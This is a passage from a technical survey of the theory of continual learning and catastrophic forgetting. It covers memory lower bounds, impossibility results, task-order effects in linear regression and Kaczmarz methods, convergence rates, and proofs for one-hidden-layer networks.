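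Two numbers describe the problem. One is b, the number of bits needed to write down an example. The other is d, the "VC dimension" of the class, which is the largest number of examples that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. Writing down any function in the class takes at most about d × b bits, so the joint solution is small. Chen and colleagues prove that for some classes, with k tasks followed by one more, every learner needs at least about

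k × d × b / ε bits

This is roughly the memory needed to store a separate training set for every task. If d is 100, b is 1,000, k is 100 and ε is 1%, the joint solution takes about 100,000 bits and the learner needs about a billion, ignoring constant factors. In the paper's words, there is no "quantity discount" for learning the tasks one after another.

A simplified version of their construction shows why. The possible examples are divided into k blocks of d cells, and each cell contains one special example. Each of the first k tasks shows the special examples of a different block, all labelled "yes". The last task shows a large random selection of the ordinary examples from just one block, all labelled "no". A simple function fits all the tasks by answering "yes" to everything except the ordinary examples in that block. But the learner finds out which block matters only in the last task,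 when it can no longer look at the special examples, so to learn this function it must have remembered the special examples of all k blocks. It could instead memorise the ordinary examples from the last task and answer "yes" to everything else, but there are so many of them that this takes just as much memory.

The formal proof models this as a game with three players, and the third player is its main innovation. Alice holds the first k tasks and sends a message to Bob, who holds the last task and sends a message to Charlie, who has to label a single test example. With only Alice and Bob, Alice could send one function that fits her tasks and Bob could correct it with his data, which would take only d × b bits. Charlie has no data, so Bob has to fit the corrected function into a message as well, just as a learner has to store its final function in its limited memory.

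The bound falls sharply if the learner can go through the whole series of tasks more than once. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that makes c passes and needs about

(k / ε)^(2/c) × d × b bits

apart from logarithmic factors. In the example above, k/ε is 10,000. Four passes bring the memory down from 10,000 times the size of one solution to about 100 times, and eight passes bring it down to about 10 times. Two passes give no saving under this formula. The algorithm uses boosting: on each pass it trains a rough classifier that concentrates on the examples that earlier ones got wrong, and in the end it takes a majority vote. The vote is usually not a member of the original class of functions. If the learner has to output a member of the class, c passes can reduce the memory by a factor of roughly c³ at most.

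The full bound applies only when the learner sees the tasks once, in sequence, because a second pass brings back old data, as replay does. It also applies only to classes that Chen and colleagues built to be difficult, and natural tasks may need far less memory. The memory includes the weights, and a billion bits is about 31 million weights at 32 bits each. That is a small network today, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large network learning a hundred such tasks in sequence.

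### Committing before the next task arrives

*Continual learning* (Peng and Risteski, 2022) studies a learner that could run into trouble even with plenty of memory. The network computes a small number of features from each input, and all tasks share them. Each task has its own linear classifier, which combines the features into an answer. The learner knows which task an input belongs to. When it moves on to the next task, it can change the shared features but not the old classifiers, because it no longer has the data to refit them.

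If the features are linear functions of the input, this can work. Peng and Risteski's algorithm, DPGrad, is gradient descent restricted to changing the features only in directions that do not interfere with the features earlier tasks rely on. They prove that it learns each new task and keeps the error on all the old ones below any chosen level. The proof assumes that the inputs are centred and evenly spread, and that each new task either needs no new feature or needs one that clearly differs from the old ones. Sharing the features saves memory. With 10,000 input dimensions, 10 features and 1,000 tasks, separate linear models would need 10 million numbers, while the shared features and the classifiers need 110,000.

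With non-linear features the guarantee is impossible in general, and the counterexample needs only two tasks. Each input has three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, drawn uniformly from a ball. The network has two weights and computes two features:

- feature 1 = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)²
- feature 2 = (w₁x₂ + w₂x₃)²

The right answer in the first task is x₂², and the learner has two good ways to get it. With the weights (0, 1), the features are x₂² and x₃², and the classifier should read the first. With the weights (1, 0), the features are x₁² and x₂², and the classifier should read the second. In the second task, the right answer is x₁² or x₃², each with probability one half.

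Suppose the learner chose the weights (0, 1) and the second task is x₁². With these weights, neither feature contains x₁. If the learner switches to the weights (1, 0), it can solve the second task, but the first classifier still reads feature 1, which is now x₁² instead of x₂². If it had chosen (1, 0) for the first task, a second task of x₃² would have caused the same problem. Peng and Risteski prove that whatever the learner does in the first task, at least one of the two possible second tasks leaves it with a squared error above 1/1000 somewhere, even with unlimited data and computing time.

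This obstruction depends on the rule against changing old classifiers. A learner that kept the old weights and classifier could use them to infer that the first task was x₂² and switch its classifier to feature 2. It could also store separate features for each task, which Peng and Risteski say their result does not rule out. In this counterexample, as in Knoblauch and colleagues' argument, the learner drops a solution that it later needs. But here it loses the solution by fixing the classifier too early, and a few extra bits of storage would be enough to recover it.

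### Counting bits

The simplest limit is the size of the model. A network with a million parameters at 8 bits each can hold 8 million bits. If every task needs 10,000 bits that are independent of all the other tasks, the network is full after

8,000,000 / 10,000 = 800 tasks

By the 801st task, the network must lack some of the information that at least one task needs. No training method can change this, not even training on all 801 tasks at once.

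The number of tasks a network can store depends heavily on whether the tasks are independent. If 9,000 of the 10,000 bits are common to all the tasks and only 1,000 are specific to each, the same network has room for 7,991 tasks instead of 800. A model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each would have room for 80 million independent 10,000-bit tasks. The real numbers are lower because a network cannot use every bit of its parameters. Still, this limit seldom explains forgetting in experiments, where a network often fails on the first of two small tasks after training on the second.

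### Cheng's impossibility triangle

In *Context Channel Capacity*, Cheng (2026) uses this count to argue that forgetting is inevitable. The argument starts with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Once a network has finished task 1 and trains on independent later tasks, anything its weights reveal about task 1's data must come from the weights it had at the end of task 1. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, the information in the weights about task 1 cannot increase after that point.

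Cheng presents this as a proof that forgetting is inevitable, but the theorem allows the network's information about old data to stay the same. In the first section's example, where the weights moved from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the network lost no information about the first task. The theorem shows only that a network cannot recover information about old data that it has completely lost unless it sees such data again.

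The "impossibility triangle" is Cheng's next theorem. According to it, a learner that updates its weights from task to task cannot have all of these properties:

- zero forgetting
- online learning, in which each update uses only the current weights and the current task's data
- a fixed number of parameters

This proof also works by counting bits. It reaches a contradiction only when the number of tasks exceeds the model's capacity divided by the bits each task needs, so it rules out nothing for shorter sequences. The online learning condition is unnecessary, because a network with a fixed number of parameters has the same capacity however it trains. The proof must also assume that the learner learns something from each task, since a network that never changes its weights has all three properties.

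Cheng nevertheless applies the triangle to an experiment with only five tasks, the pairs of handwritten digits described in the first section. The network has about 235,000 parameters, or 7.5 million bits at 32 bits each. Memorising the labels of all 60,000 training digits would take about 200,000 bits, less than 3% of that, so a lack of capacity cannot be why the network forgets.

The main new idea in the paper is the "context channel". A context signal is any input that carries information about which task the network currently faces, and the capacity of the channel is the largest number of bits of that signal that can affect the weights the network uses for its predictions. With five equally likely tasks, the identity of the task is worth log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Cheng claims that

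average forgetting ≥ (1 − context capacity / 2.32) × maximal forgetting

where maximal forgetting is that of a network that retains only its latest task. It would follow that any method without a context signal forgets as much as possible, whatever its learning algorithm.

Cheng's own measurements contradict this. The methods measured include elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, and Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to preserve its old outputs while it learns new ones. By Cheng's account, every method in the table below except the HyperNetwork has a context capacity of zero.

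| Method | Final accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 18.7% | 97.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 18.9% | 97.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 24.2% | 54.8% |
| Replay | 85.9% | 12.5% |
| HyperNetwork | 98.8% | 0.0% |

If the claim were true, replay would forget about as much as plain SGD. It forgot about an eighth as much.

The proof has two faults that explain the conflict. First, its last step drops a "−1" from a lower bound, which makes the bound larger than the argument supports. With five tasks and no context signal, keeping the term would lower the bound from 100% to 66% of maximal forgetting. Replay forgets far less than that, so this error cannot be the whole explanation. Second, the proof assumes that weights carrying no information about the current task must be wrong for most tasks. That is true if each task needs its own weights, but a joint solution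 works for all of them. A network trained on all ten digits mixed together uses the same weights for every input and recognises all ten without a context signal.

The HyperNetwork's result does not show that learning in sequence can avoid forgetting either. A HyperNetwork generates the weights of another network, in this case from a context signal that identifies the task. It relied on that signal, since its accuracy fell by 97.6 percentage points when Cheng gave it the wrong one. But Cheng trained the generator on all five tasks together, so it never had to learn a new task after training on an old one had ended, and the experiment did not test forgetting. It shows that a network can store several tasks and switch between them on a signal, which already follows from the earlier argument about task labels.

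### A learner that never forgets

The opposite approach is to assume that a joint solution exists and ask what a perfect learner would do. Peng and colleagues call this learner the ideal continual learner. On the first task, it finds and keeps all the best parameter settings, not just one. On each later task, it searches only the settings it has kept and keeps all those that work best on the new task.

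This learner provably never forgets if some setting is among the best on every task. After the first task, it has kept all the best settings, including that one. The lowest loss it can reach on the second task within the kept set is therefore as low as the lowest loss anywhere, so every setting it now keeps is among the best on both tasks. The same argument applies to every later task. At the end, the learner has kept exactly the settings that are best on all the tasks, which under this assumption are the same ones that mixed training on all the data would aim for.

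The ideal learner also solves the two-weight example in which plain gradient descent failed. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the answer 1. Every setting with w₁ = 1 fits it, so the learner can record these solutions as one point, (1, 0), and one free direction, (0, 1). Task B has the input (1, 1) and the answer 2. Moving from (1, 0) along the free direction until B fits gives (1, 1), which solves both tasks. If task A had instead had the input (0, 1) and the answer 0, the learner would have recorded the same point with the free direction (1, 0) and ended at (2, 0), which also solves both tasks. For linear regression in general, Peng and colleagues show that the learner needs to store only one solution and the free directions, and that the number of free directions never grows.

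This is infeasible for a neural network because it would require the complete set of best settings, not just one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and use the word "ideal" to signal it. They also argue that the requirement is unavoidable. If the stored information does not show that a setting is still among the best, and only that setting also works for later tasks, the learner will either forget or wrongly conclude that no joint solution exists. This argument is close to Knoblauch and colleagues' case for perfect memory.

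Peng and colleagues add that assuming a shared solution avoids the NP-hardness. The assumption settles whether the solution sets meet, but a joint solution can still be hard to find. In the 3-SAT example, a polynomial-time method that found the joint weights whenever they exist would solve 3-SAT in general, so knowing that they exist does not make them easy to find. In linear regression, finding a joint solution is easy even without the assumption.

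None of these limits is specific to gradient descent. Knoblauch and colleagues let the learner update its parameters in any way, Chen and colleagues give it unlimited computing time, and the count of bits applies to any set of stored numbers, so the limits would also hold for Sutton's learned step sizes. They also do not rule out reaching the joint solution by gradient descent. Peng and colleagues show that, in linear regression, gradient descent converges to the joint solution if each step moves only along the free directions. Plain gradient descent does not store those directions, so whether it ends near a joint solution depends on how the tasks' solution sets lie relative to each other and on the order in which the tasks arrive.

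## Linear regression on a sequence of tasks

In a linear model, one can calculate exactly which weights plain gradient descent reaches after any sequence of tasks. Evron and colleagues did this in 2022 for a model whose output is w · x, the inner product of the weights and the input, trained with the squared loss on each task until it fits that task perfectly. The model can forget nothing or almost everything, even when a single set of weights fits every task. How much it forgets depends on the angles between the tasks' inputs and on the order of the tasks.

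### Gradient descent stops at the nearest solution

For one example with input x and right answer y, the gradient of the squared loss is

2 × (w · x − y) × x

In linear regression, the gradient of the loss on one example is always a multiple of the example's input x, so each step moves the weights along x. Training on a task with several examples changes the weights only by a linear combination of the task's inputs, so the part of the weights perpendicular to all those inputs does not change.

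The solution set lies at right angles to this movement. If two settings of the weights both fit a task perfectly, they give the same output on each of its inputs, so the difference between the settings is perpendicular to each input. The solution set is therefore flat (a line, if there are two weights and one example), and because gradient descent moves perpendicular to it, training ends at the perfect fit nearest to where it started. This follows from the form of the gradient, not from any term in the loss, and it also holds for SGD as long as the step size is small enough for training to converge.

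For a task with one example, training ends at

new w = old w + (y − old w · x) / |x|² × x

where |x| is the length of x. In the first section's example, where training stopped at (1.5, 0.5), the error was 1 and |x|² was 2, so each weight rose by 0.5. For a task with several examples, the formula is

new w = old w + X⁺(y − X × old w)

Here X is a matrix with one input per row, and y is the list of right answers. X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X, which converts a list of errors into the smallest change in the weights that corrects them.

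Stefan Kaczmarz published the one-example formula in 1937 as a way to solve a system of linear equations one equation at a time, and the first medical scanner used it, according to Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*. Results about the Kaczmarz method are therefore also results about forgetting.

### Closer to the joint solution but worse on the old task

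If the inputs from all the tasks are linearly independent, a joint solution exists whatever the right answers are. Evron and colleagues assume that a joint solution w* exists and scale the problem so that w* and each input have length at most 1. For a task with several examples, the limit applies to the norm of the matrix X. With this scaling, the average loss on the tasks seen so far lies between 0 and 1.

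The old weights, the new weights and w* form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras

|new w − w*|² = |old w − w*|² − |new w − old w|²

Training on a task therefore never moves the weights farther from the joint solution, but it can still raise the loss on earlier tasks, as a small example shows.

Task 1 has the input (1, 0) and the answer 0, so any weights with w₁ = 0 fit it. Task 2 has the input (0.707, 0.707) and the answer 0.707, so it needs w₁ + w₂ = 1. The joint solution is (0, 1). If the weights start at (0, 0), they already fit task 1. Training on task 2 moves both weights equally, to (0.5, 0.5). The output on task 1's input is now 0.5 instead of 0, a squared error of 0.25, although the squared distance to the joint solution has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

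If the two tasks are repeated, the loss on task 1 shrinks. Training on task 1 again moves the weights to (0, 0.5), and training on task 2 then moves them to (0.25, 0.75), which leaves a loss of 0.0625 on task 1. A third round ends at (0.125, 0.875) with a loss of 0.0156. Each round cuts the loss to a quarter, using only gradient descent on the current task.

### The angle between two tasks

In the example, the angle between the two inputs is 45 degrees. For inputs of length 1 at any other angle θ, with the same task 1 and the same joint solution, the loss on task 1 after the first round is

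sin²θ × cos²θ

The factor sin²θ is the squared distance that the weights move to fit task 2, and cos²θ is the share of it that lies along task 1's input. If the inputs are nearly parallel, the weights already almost fit task 2 and hardly move. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the weights move a long way, but in a direction that barely affects task 1. The loss is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and largest at 45 degrees.

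After n rounds, the loss on task 1 is sin²θ × (cos²θ)^(2n−1), which gives these values:

| Angle between the inputs | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 30° | 0.188 | 0.105 | 0.001 |
| 45° | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.000001 |
| 60° | 0.188 | 0.012 | below 0.000001 |
| 80° | 0.029 | 0.00003 | below 0.000001 |

The angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting shrinks with repetition, from 45 degrees after one round to 30 after two and about 13 after ten. Nearly parallel tasks cause little forgetting at first, but each round also removes very little of it.

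This corrected a 2021 conclusion by Doan and colleagues that forgetting is worse when tasks are more similar. Evron and colleagues trace that conclusion to an upper limit on forgetting that was too loose to support it. The limit rises with similarity, but the exact amount of forgetting falls to zero as the angle does. The conclusion does hold for tasks that are repeated many times, where small angles eventually lead to the most forgetting.

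Tasks with several examples have more than one angle between them. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in the span of task 1's inputs and a direction in the span of task 2's. Each later principal angle is the smallest angle between two such directions that are perpendicular to those already chosen. Evron and colleagues prove that training on task 1 and then task 2 causes no forgetting, whatever the right answers are, exactly when every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

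This covers more than identical and unrelated tasks. When a joint solution exists and task 2's inputs span everything that task 1's inputs span, any perfect fit to task 2 also fits task 1. If instead task 1's inputs span everything that task 2's do, the weights already fit task 2 and do not move. Two tasks can also share some directions and differ completely in the rest. With three weights, task 1 might use only the first two input values and task 2 only the last two, with examples that vary in both values. The principal angles are then 0 and 90 degrees, and training on task 2 causes no forgetting.

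The theorem covers all possible answers, so at other angles forgetting is possible but not certain. If the weights already fit task 2, training on it doesn't change them, whatever the angle.

### A bad order can erase almost everything

Suppose task 1 is the same as before and the last task has the input (0, 1) and the answer 1. The inputs are perpendicular, so training on the last task right after task 1 moves the weights from (0, 0) to the joint solution, (0, 1), without forgetting.

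The result changes if 99 tasks come in between, with inputs that turn by 0.9 degrees at a time from (1, 0) towards (0, 1) and answers that the weights (0, 1) fit exactly. At each step the weights already nearly fit the next task, so they barely move. Each step removes only about 0.025% of the squared distance to the joint solution, and after the last task the weights are at about (0.99, 1). The output on task 1's input is then 0.99 instead of 0, a loss of 0.98. Going straight from task 1 to the last task would have kept that output at 0.

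In this sequence the middle tasks are only partly forgotten, so the average loss is about 0.5. Evron and colleagues push the average towards its maximum of 1 by placing most of the tasks close to the first and almost perpendicular to the last. With k tasks, each seen once, the worst average loss is at least 1 − c/√k for some constant c. Plain gradient descent can therefore fail almost completely in the setting that is easiest to analyse, even though a single solution fits all the tasks.

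In such a sequence, a learner's loss on each new task is close to zero even before it trains on that task, so it would seem to be doing well throughout. Evron and colleagues contrast this quantity, called regret, with forgetting. A series of perpendicular tasks, for example, has high regret but no forgetting.

### Tasks that return in a fixed cycle

This catastrophic forgetting depends on seeing each task only once. But some kinds of data recur, such as weekday and weekend data or seasonal data in online shopping. Evron and colleagues prove that when a fixed set of T tasks repeats in the same order, the average loss falls to zero as training continues, regardless of how the tasks are positioned relative to each other. In these formulas, k counts every visit to a task, so 10 rounds of 5 tasks make k = 50.

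For two tasks, the worst case is close to 0.18/k. For three or more, the average loss after more than T rounds is at most the smaller of

T² / √k and T² × (d − r) / (2k)

where d is the number of weights and r is the largest number of independent inputs in any task. Some sets of tasks lose at least T² / (24ek), where e ≈ 2.72, so the dependence on T² is real.

These guarantees are useful only after many rounds. With 100 tasks, T²/√k drops below 1, the largest possible loss, only after 100 million visits, or a million rounds. A later bound by Kong and colleagues, proportional to T³/k, becomes useful after roughly 10,000 rounds.

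The bounds hold even when the weights approach the joint solution extremely slowly. If two solution lines are nearly parallel, a point can be very close to both and still far from where they cross. Forgetting depends only on the distance to the lines. Earlier work on repeated projections mostly measured the distance to the crossing point, and that distance has no useful worst-case bound.

Yu and Diakonikolas found a sharper result for tasks with one example each. If the inputs have length 1 and the weights start at a distance of at most 1 from the joint solution, the total loss over all tasks after n rounds is at most

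(r − 1) × S / n

where r is now the number of independent inputs in the whole set and S is the sum, over every pair of tasks, of the squared cosine of the angle between their inputs. In the 45-degree example, r is 2 and S is 0.5, which allows a total loss of 0.5 after one round; the actual figure is 0.25. If the inputs are all perpendicular, S is zero, and if they are all parallel, r is 1, so in both cases one round is enough. Their exact bounds also depend on the order of the tasks within the cycle.

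### Random order

If each new task is drawn at random, a simple argument suggests how fast forgetting should fall. Suppose each task has one example with an input of length 1, and the weights start at a distance of 1 from w*. The loss on a new task before training on it equals the squared distance the weights then move to fit it. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance to w* falls by the same amount. These drops add up to at most 1, so the loss on the next task, averaged over k tasks, is at most 1/k.

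That average covers all of training, but a learner uses the final weights, and it took several years to prove that these are about as good. In 2022, Evron and colleagues proved a limit of 9(d − r)/k, where r is now the average number of independent inputs per task. For a model with a million weights and tasks of a thousand examples, the limit falls below 1 only after about nine million tasks, so it gives little support to the idea that large models forget less.

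Evron, Levinstein and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of weights in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025). They showed that fitting a task to convergence is the same as taking one SGD step on a modified loss, half the squared distance to the task's solution set. The step size is 1, which takes the weights all the way to the solution set. Existing theorems about the last step of SGD only covered smaller step sizes, so they developed a new analysis, which gave an upper bound proportional to 1/k^(1/4). Attia and colleagues improved this to 1/√k in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025).

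Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, obtained a much better rate by adding a penalty of (λ/2) × |w − old w|² to half the squared error on each task. The penalty holds the weights near their previous values. For one example with an input of length 1, the weights move only a fraction 1/(1 + λ) of the way to the solution set. With λ = 1, training on task 2 in the 45-degree example stops at (0.25, 0.25). This reduces the loss on task 1 from 0.25 to 0.0625 but leaves a loss of 0.125 on task 2. A fixed λ, chosen according to the number of tasks to come, gives a rate of (log k)/k, and a λ that increases from task to task gives 1/k. Limiting the number of gradient steps has the same effect as the penalty, so taking fewer steps on later tasks corresponds to increasing λ.

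Levinstein and colleagues also prove that no method can beat 1/k in the worst case, because the learner may not have seen some of the tasks. If a task has a 1/k chance of being drawn each time, there is about a 37% chance that it never appears in k draws, in which case no algorithm can determine its answer.

Two 2026 papers by Dereziński and Dong showed that the best rate does not require the penalty, as it had seemed to in 2025. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* proved a rate of 1/k^(3/4) without a penalty, and two months later *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* improved this to 1/k. The second paper bounds the expected loss on the next task by 3/(k + 1), only about three times the average from the simple argument.

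| Year | Training on each task | Rate, ignoring constants | Tasks needed to bring the rate down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | To convergence | (d − r)/k | 100 × (d − r) |
| 2025 | To convergence | 1/k^(1/4) | 100,000,000 |
| 2025 | To convergence | 1/√k | 10,000 |
| 2025 | With a fixed penalty | (log k)/k | about 650 |
| 2025 | With an increasing penalty | 1/k | 100 |
| 2026 | To convergence | 1/k^(3/4) | about 460 |
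| 2026 | To convergence | 1/k | 100 |

The proof of the last result compares a random sequence of k + 1 tasks with the same sequence after one task is removed. Whichever task is removed, the rest form a random sequence of k tasks, so the expected drop in squared distance caused by the last task equals the average effect of removing a task. The effects of all k + 1 removals add up to at most 3, so their average is at most 3/(k + 1). AI models found the argument. Google's Gemini Deep Think linked the problem to a branch of functional analysis, but its proof had gaps and cited a theorem that does not exist. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro, given Gemini's idea, completed the proof.

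*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) proves a bound on forgetting using only standard tools of convex optimisation. With losses scaled so that the largest possible is 1, the expected average loss over the tasks seen is at most 20/k after k random tasks, whatever the number of weights or the number of tasks in the pool. After a thousand tasks, the bound is 2% of the largest possible loss.

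Because this is an average over all the tasks seen, it can be small even if a few tasks are completely forgotten. An average of 20/k over k tasks means a total loss of 20, and the loss on one task is at most 1, so as many as 20 tasks could be forgotten this way. If task 1 of the 45-degree example comes up once and every later task is a copy of task 2, the loss on task 1 stays at 0.25 while the average falls as 0.25/k. Plain gradient descent with random tasks preserves what the tasks have in common much better than it preserves a rare exception.

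### Shuffling without repetition

These guarantees do not require tasks to repeat. Evron and colleagues first proved this in 2025, for a learner that sees each of T tasks once in random order. The expected average loss is at most proportional to 1/T^(1/4), so it approaches zero as the sequence grows. Attia and colleagues' rate of 1/√T also covers this case. Schliserman and Koren's limit applies to independent draws from any pool of tasks, including one so large that the same task almost never repeats.

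The sequence of slowly turning tasks shows why shuffling helps. In the original order, each task removes about 0.025% of the squared distance to the joint solution. A jump between two tasks picked at random from the same sequence removes about 30% on average, and after a few dozen such jumps the weights are practically at the joint solution. The tasks are the same in both cases, and the learner never keeps a record of old ones.

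A random order does not always beat a fixed cycle. It clearly did in a demonstration that Evron and colleagues designed to be hard for cycles, with 128 tasks and two weights. But cycles are faster when the inputs have little correlation, as is common in medical imaging, and Yu and Diakonikolas explain why.

### Choosing the order

If we can choose the task order, the Pythagoras formula suggests always training next on the task that would move the weights furthest, since this brings them closest to the joint solution. This rule tends to put dissimilar tasks next to each other. In *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) tested it along with a variant that picks the task with the highest current loss. On 50 random regression tasks with 100 weights, both reduced the average loss faster than a random order. Both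 also did better than a random order on 50 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-100 images, where the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed network and used a penalty like that of Levinstein and colleagues.

The advantage is not guaranteed. For any number of weights d of 30 or more, Tsipory and colleagues construct a set of d − 1 tasks on which a single pass in either greedy order ends with an average loss of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d). With 1,000 weights this is about 0.125, and it does not shrink as the number of tasks grows, whereas a random order would bring the loss towards zero. A greedy order uses up the most dissimilar tasks early, which they think is why it also slows down on random data. If tasks may repeat, the loss under the greedy order does go to zero, at a rate no slower than 1/k^(1/3). They also propose starting with the greedy order and switching to a random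 one when the movements become small, which keeps the guarantees of a random order even in a single pass.

The rule is meant to reduce the final loss over all tasks. A system that has to perform well on each new task as it arrives may do better with similar tasks in succession, because its current weights already nearly fit the next one. Consecutive tasks were also similar in the slowly turning sequence, which caused forgetting.

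### When no joint solution exists

All the guarantees so far require a point that lies in every solution set. Without one, the Pythagoras formula has no w* to use, and the weights may never converge. Take three tasks: the input (1, 0) with the answer 0, the input (0, 1) with the answer 0, and the input (1, 1) with the answer 1. Any two have a joint solution, but all three do not. Training on them repeatedly in this order takes the weights through (0, 0.5), (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) forever. The average loss at the end of each round is 0.167, compared with 0.111 at the best compromise, (1/3, 1/3).

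Repeating the tasks does not help in the first section's example of contradictory tasks, where the same input has the answer 0 in one task and 1 in the other. With one weight and an input of 1, training on either task to convergence sets the weight to that task's answer. The loss is then 0 on that task and 1 on the other, so the average is 0.5, while the best possible average is 0.25.

Smaller movements do. If training takes the weight only a tenth of the way to each new answer and the two tasks come up at random, the weight ends up hovering around 0.5, and the average loss is about 0.263. Schliserman and Koren's general bound has the same structure. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that matters only when the step size h is very large, it is proportional to

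1 / (h × k) + h × σ²

where σ² measures how strongly the tasks' gradients disagree at the best compromise. The first term falls with the number of tasks, but the second does not, and full convergence on each task corresponds to a large h. A small h reduces the second term, but then the weights take longer to reach the compromise. A value of h chosen for the number of tasks to come gives a rate of about 1/k + σ/√k. A learner that follows this advice no longer fits each new task completely.

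A good compromise also needs information about the old tasks. *PMF-CL* (2026), a method for conflicting tasks, calculates a weighted compromise from the best weights for each past task and a matrix that summarises that task's inputs. Plain gradient descent keeps neither, and its final weights depend on which task came last. The new data may correct the old, in which case the user wants the model to forget. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues give this as one reason for assuming that a joint solution exists, which rules out tasks that contradict each other.

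These results also hold for networks in lazy training, which behave like linear models. Other networks usually have curved solution sets. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) proves that, for a class of deep networks, training on each task with a very weak penalty on changes to the weights still approaches a series of projections onto the tasks' solution sets. But projecting onto a curved set can move the weights farther from a solution to all the tasks, which never happens when the set is flat.

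## Small neural networks with proved results

Two recent theorems come from tracking plain gradient descent, without projections, step by step in networks with one hidden layer. Taheri and colleagues proved that forgetting can be arbitrarily small, as mentioned in the first section. Awano and Suzuki showed that fine-tuning on a new task can turn hidden units away from a feature they already encode.

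### Four clouds per task

In *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, each task is to classify points as "yes" or "no". In two dimensions, the points form four clouds around the origin, with the "yes" clouds to the east and west and the "no" clouds to the north and south. No straight line separates the classes, because the points in each class average to the origin.

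The data have d dimensions, and every task has the same four clouds of points in its own plane, perpendicular to the planes of all the other tasks. The cloud centres are 1/√d from the origin, and each point has random noise in all d directions.

The network has m hidden units. Each one takes the inner product of its weights with the input, squares it and halves the result. The output is the sum of these values, on average half of them with a minus sign, divided by √m. Training changes only the hidden units' weights. The label y is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The hinge loss is 1 − y × output when y × output is below 1, and zero otherwise.

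If the network is very wide and its weights stay close to their random starting values, its output after K tasks is approximately

output on x ≈ h × T × (S₁(x) + S₂(x) + … + S_K(x))

where h is the step size and T is the number of steps per task. S_j(x) is the average of (label of z) × (x · z)² over task j's training examples z. Training on a new task adds a term to this sum and leaves the old terms alone, so an old example suffers only if the new terms are not zero on it.

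Suppose there is no noise and the data are scaled so that the centres are at distance 1 from the origin. Task 1 has "yes" points at ±(1, 0, 0, 0) and "no" points at ±(0, 1, 0, 0), and task 2 has "yes" points at ±(0, 0, 1, 0) and "no" points at ±(0, 0, 0, 1). With h × T = 2, training on task 1 gives the output x₁² − x₂², which is 1 on the "yes" points of task 1 and −1 on its "no" points. Training on task 2 adds x₃² − x₄², which is zero on every point of task 1.

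This example does not need a wide network. As in linear regression, each gradient step moves a hidden unit's weights only along the current inputs, so the unit's response to an input perpendicular to them never changes. The theorem is hard to prove because the noise gives every example a small component in every direction.

### The bounds

The theorem limits test forgetting, the rise in expected loss on task k while the network trains on later tasks. Taheri and colleagues split it into two parts:

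test forgetting ≤ rise in training loss on task k + final gap between test and training loss on task k

The bound leaves out the gap between test and training loss at the end of task k because the training loss was then close to zero and the test loss cannot be negative. For example, if the training loss on task k rises from 0 to 0.05 and the test loss from 0.02 to 0.08, test forgetting is 0.06. The bound is 0.08, the sum of the 0.05 rise in training loss and the final gap of 0.03.

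With r later tasks and n training examples per task, the rise in training loss is at most about

hT√r / (d√n) + hT√r / (d²L) + (hTK)² / √m

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here L is a power of log d that reflects how small the noise is.

The first term comes from random errors in S_j, which average out when task j has more examples. More data for the new tasks therefore reduces forgetting of the old one, even though the tasks have nothing in common. The second term comes from the noise in the old example itself, a little of which lies in the new task's plane. Neither more data nor more width reduces this term. The third term is the error from treating the network as infinitely wide.

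For the gap between test and training loss, Taheri and colleagues imagine training two copies of the network, one of them with a single example of task k left out. At the end of task k, the two sets of weights differ by at most about hT/n. The later tasks train both copies on identical data, which can only multiply the difference by a factor that is close to 1 in a wide network. No single example matters much, so the network does about as well on examples it has not seen. The resulting bound on the gap is

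hT × e^(hT(r + 1)/√m) / n

The result holds for almost any data if the loss is smooth. The hinge loss has a kink, but the training covered by the theorem never reaches it.

Forgetting tends to zero as d grows if, up to logarithmic factors, h × T is about d², n is about d²K and m is at least d⁸K⁴. The noise in each direction must also be smaller than 1/√d by a power of log d, and the number of tasks can grow no faster than a power of log d. Under these conditions, the network also learns every task with a training error close to zero.

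With 50 dimensions and three tasks, the theorem's width formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ hidden units, while the paper's simulations mostly use a few hundred to a few thousand. The bound also falls slowly, only as a power of log d. For a fixed dimension and noise level, the second term keeps the bound above zero however large the network and the datasets are. The theorem therefore does not predict how much a network of ordinary size will forget.

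### What the proof depends on

When tasks are orthogonal, the new terms are almost zero on old examples. In the example without noise, suppose the "no" centres of task 2 are instead at about ±(0.3, 0, 0, 0.95), so they overlap slightly with the "yes" centres of task 1. Training on task 2 then lowers the output at (1, 0, 0, 0) from 1 to 0.91, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.09. With an overlap of 0.71, the loss would rise to 0.5. If the overlap were between two "yes" clouds, the output would rise and the loss on the old task would not. The formula for the output still holds for such data, but the cross terms can no longer be dropped from the proof, and forgetting depends on their size and sign.

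The second requirement is that the network stays close to lazy training. The sum S₁ + … + S_K is valid because the effect of a change in the weights is fixed from the start. If the weights move far from their starting values, the output also contains products of the changes made for different tasks, so it is no longer just the sum of the tasks' contributions. The third term of the bound covers these products, and it is small only if the network is very wide or the weights have moved very little.

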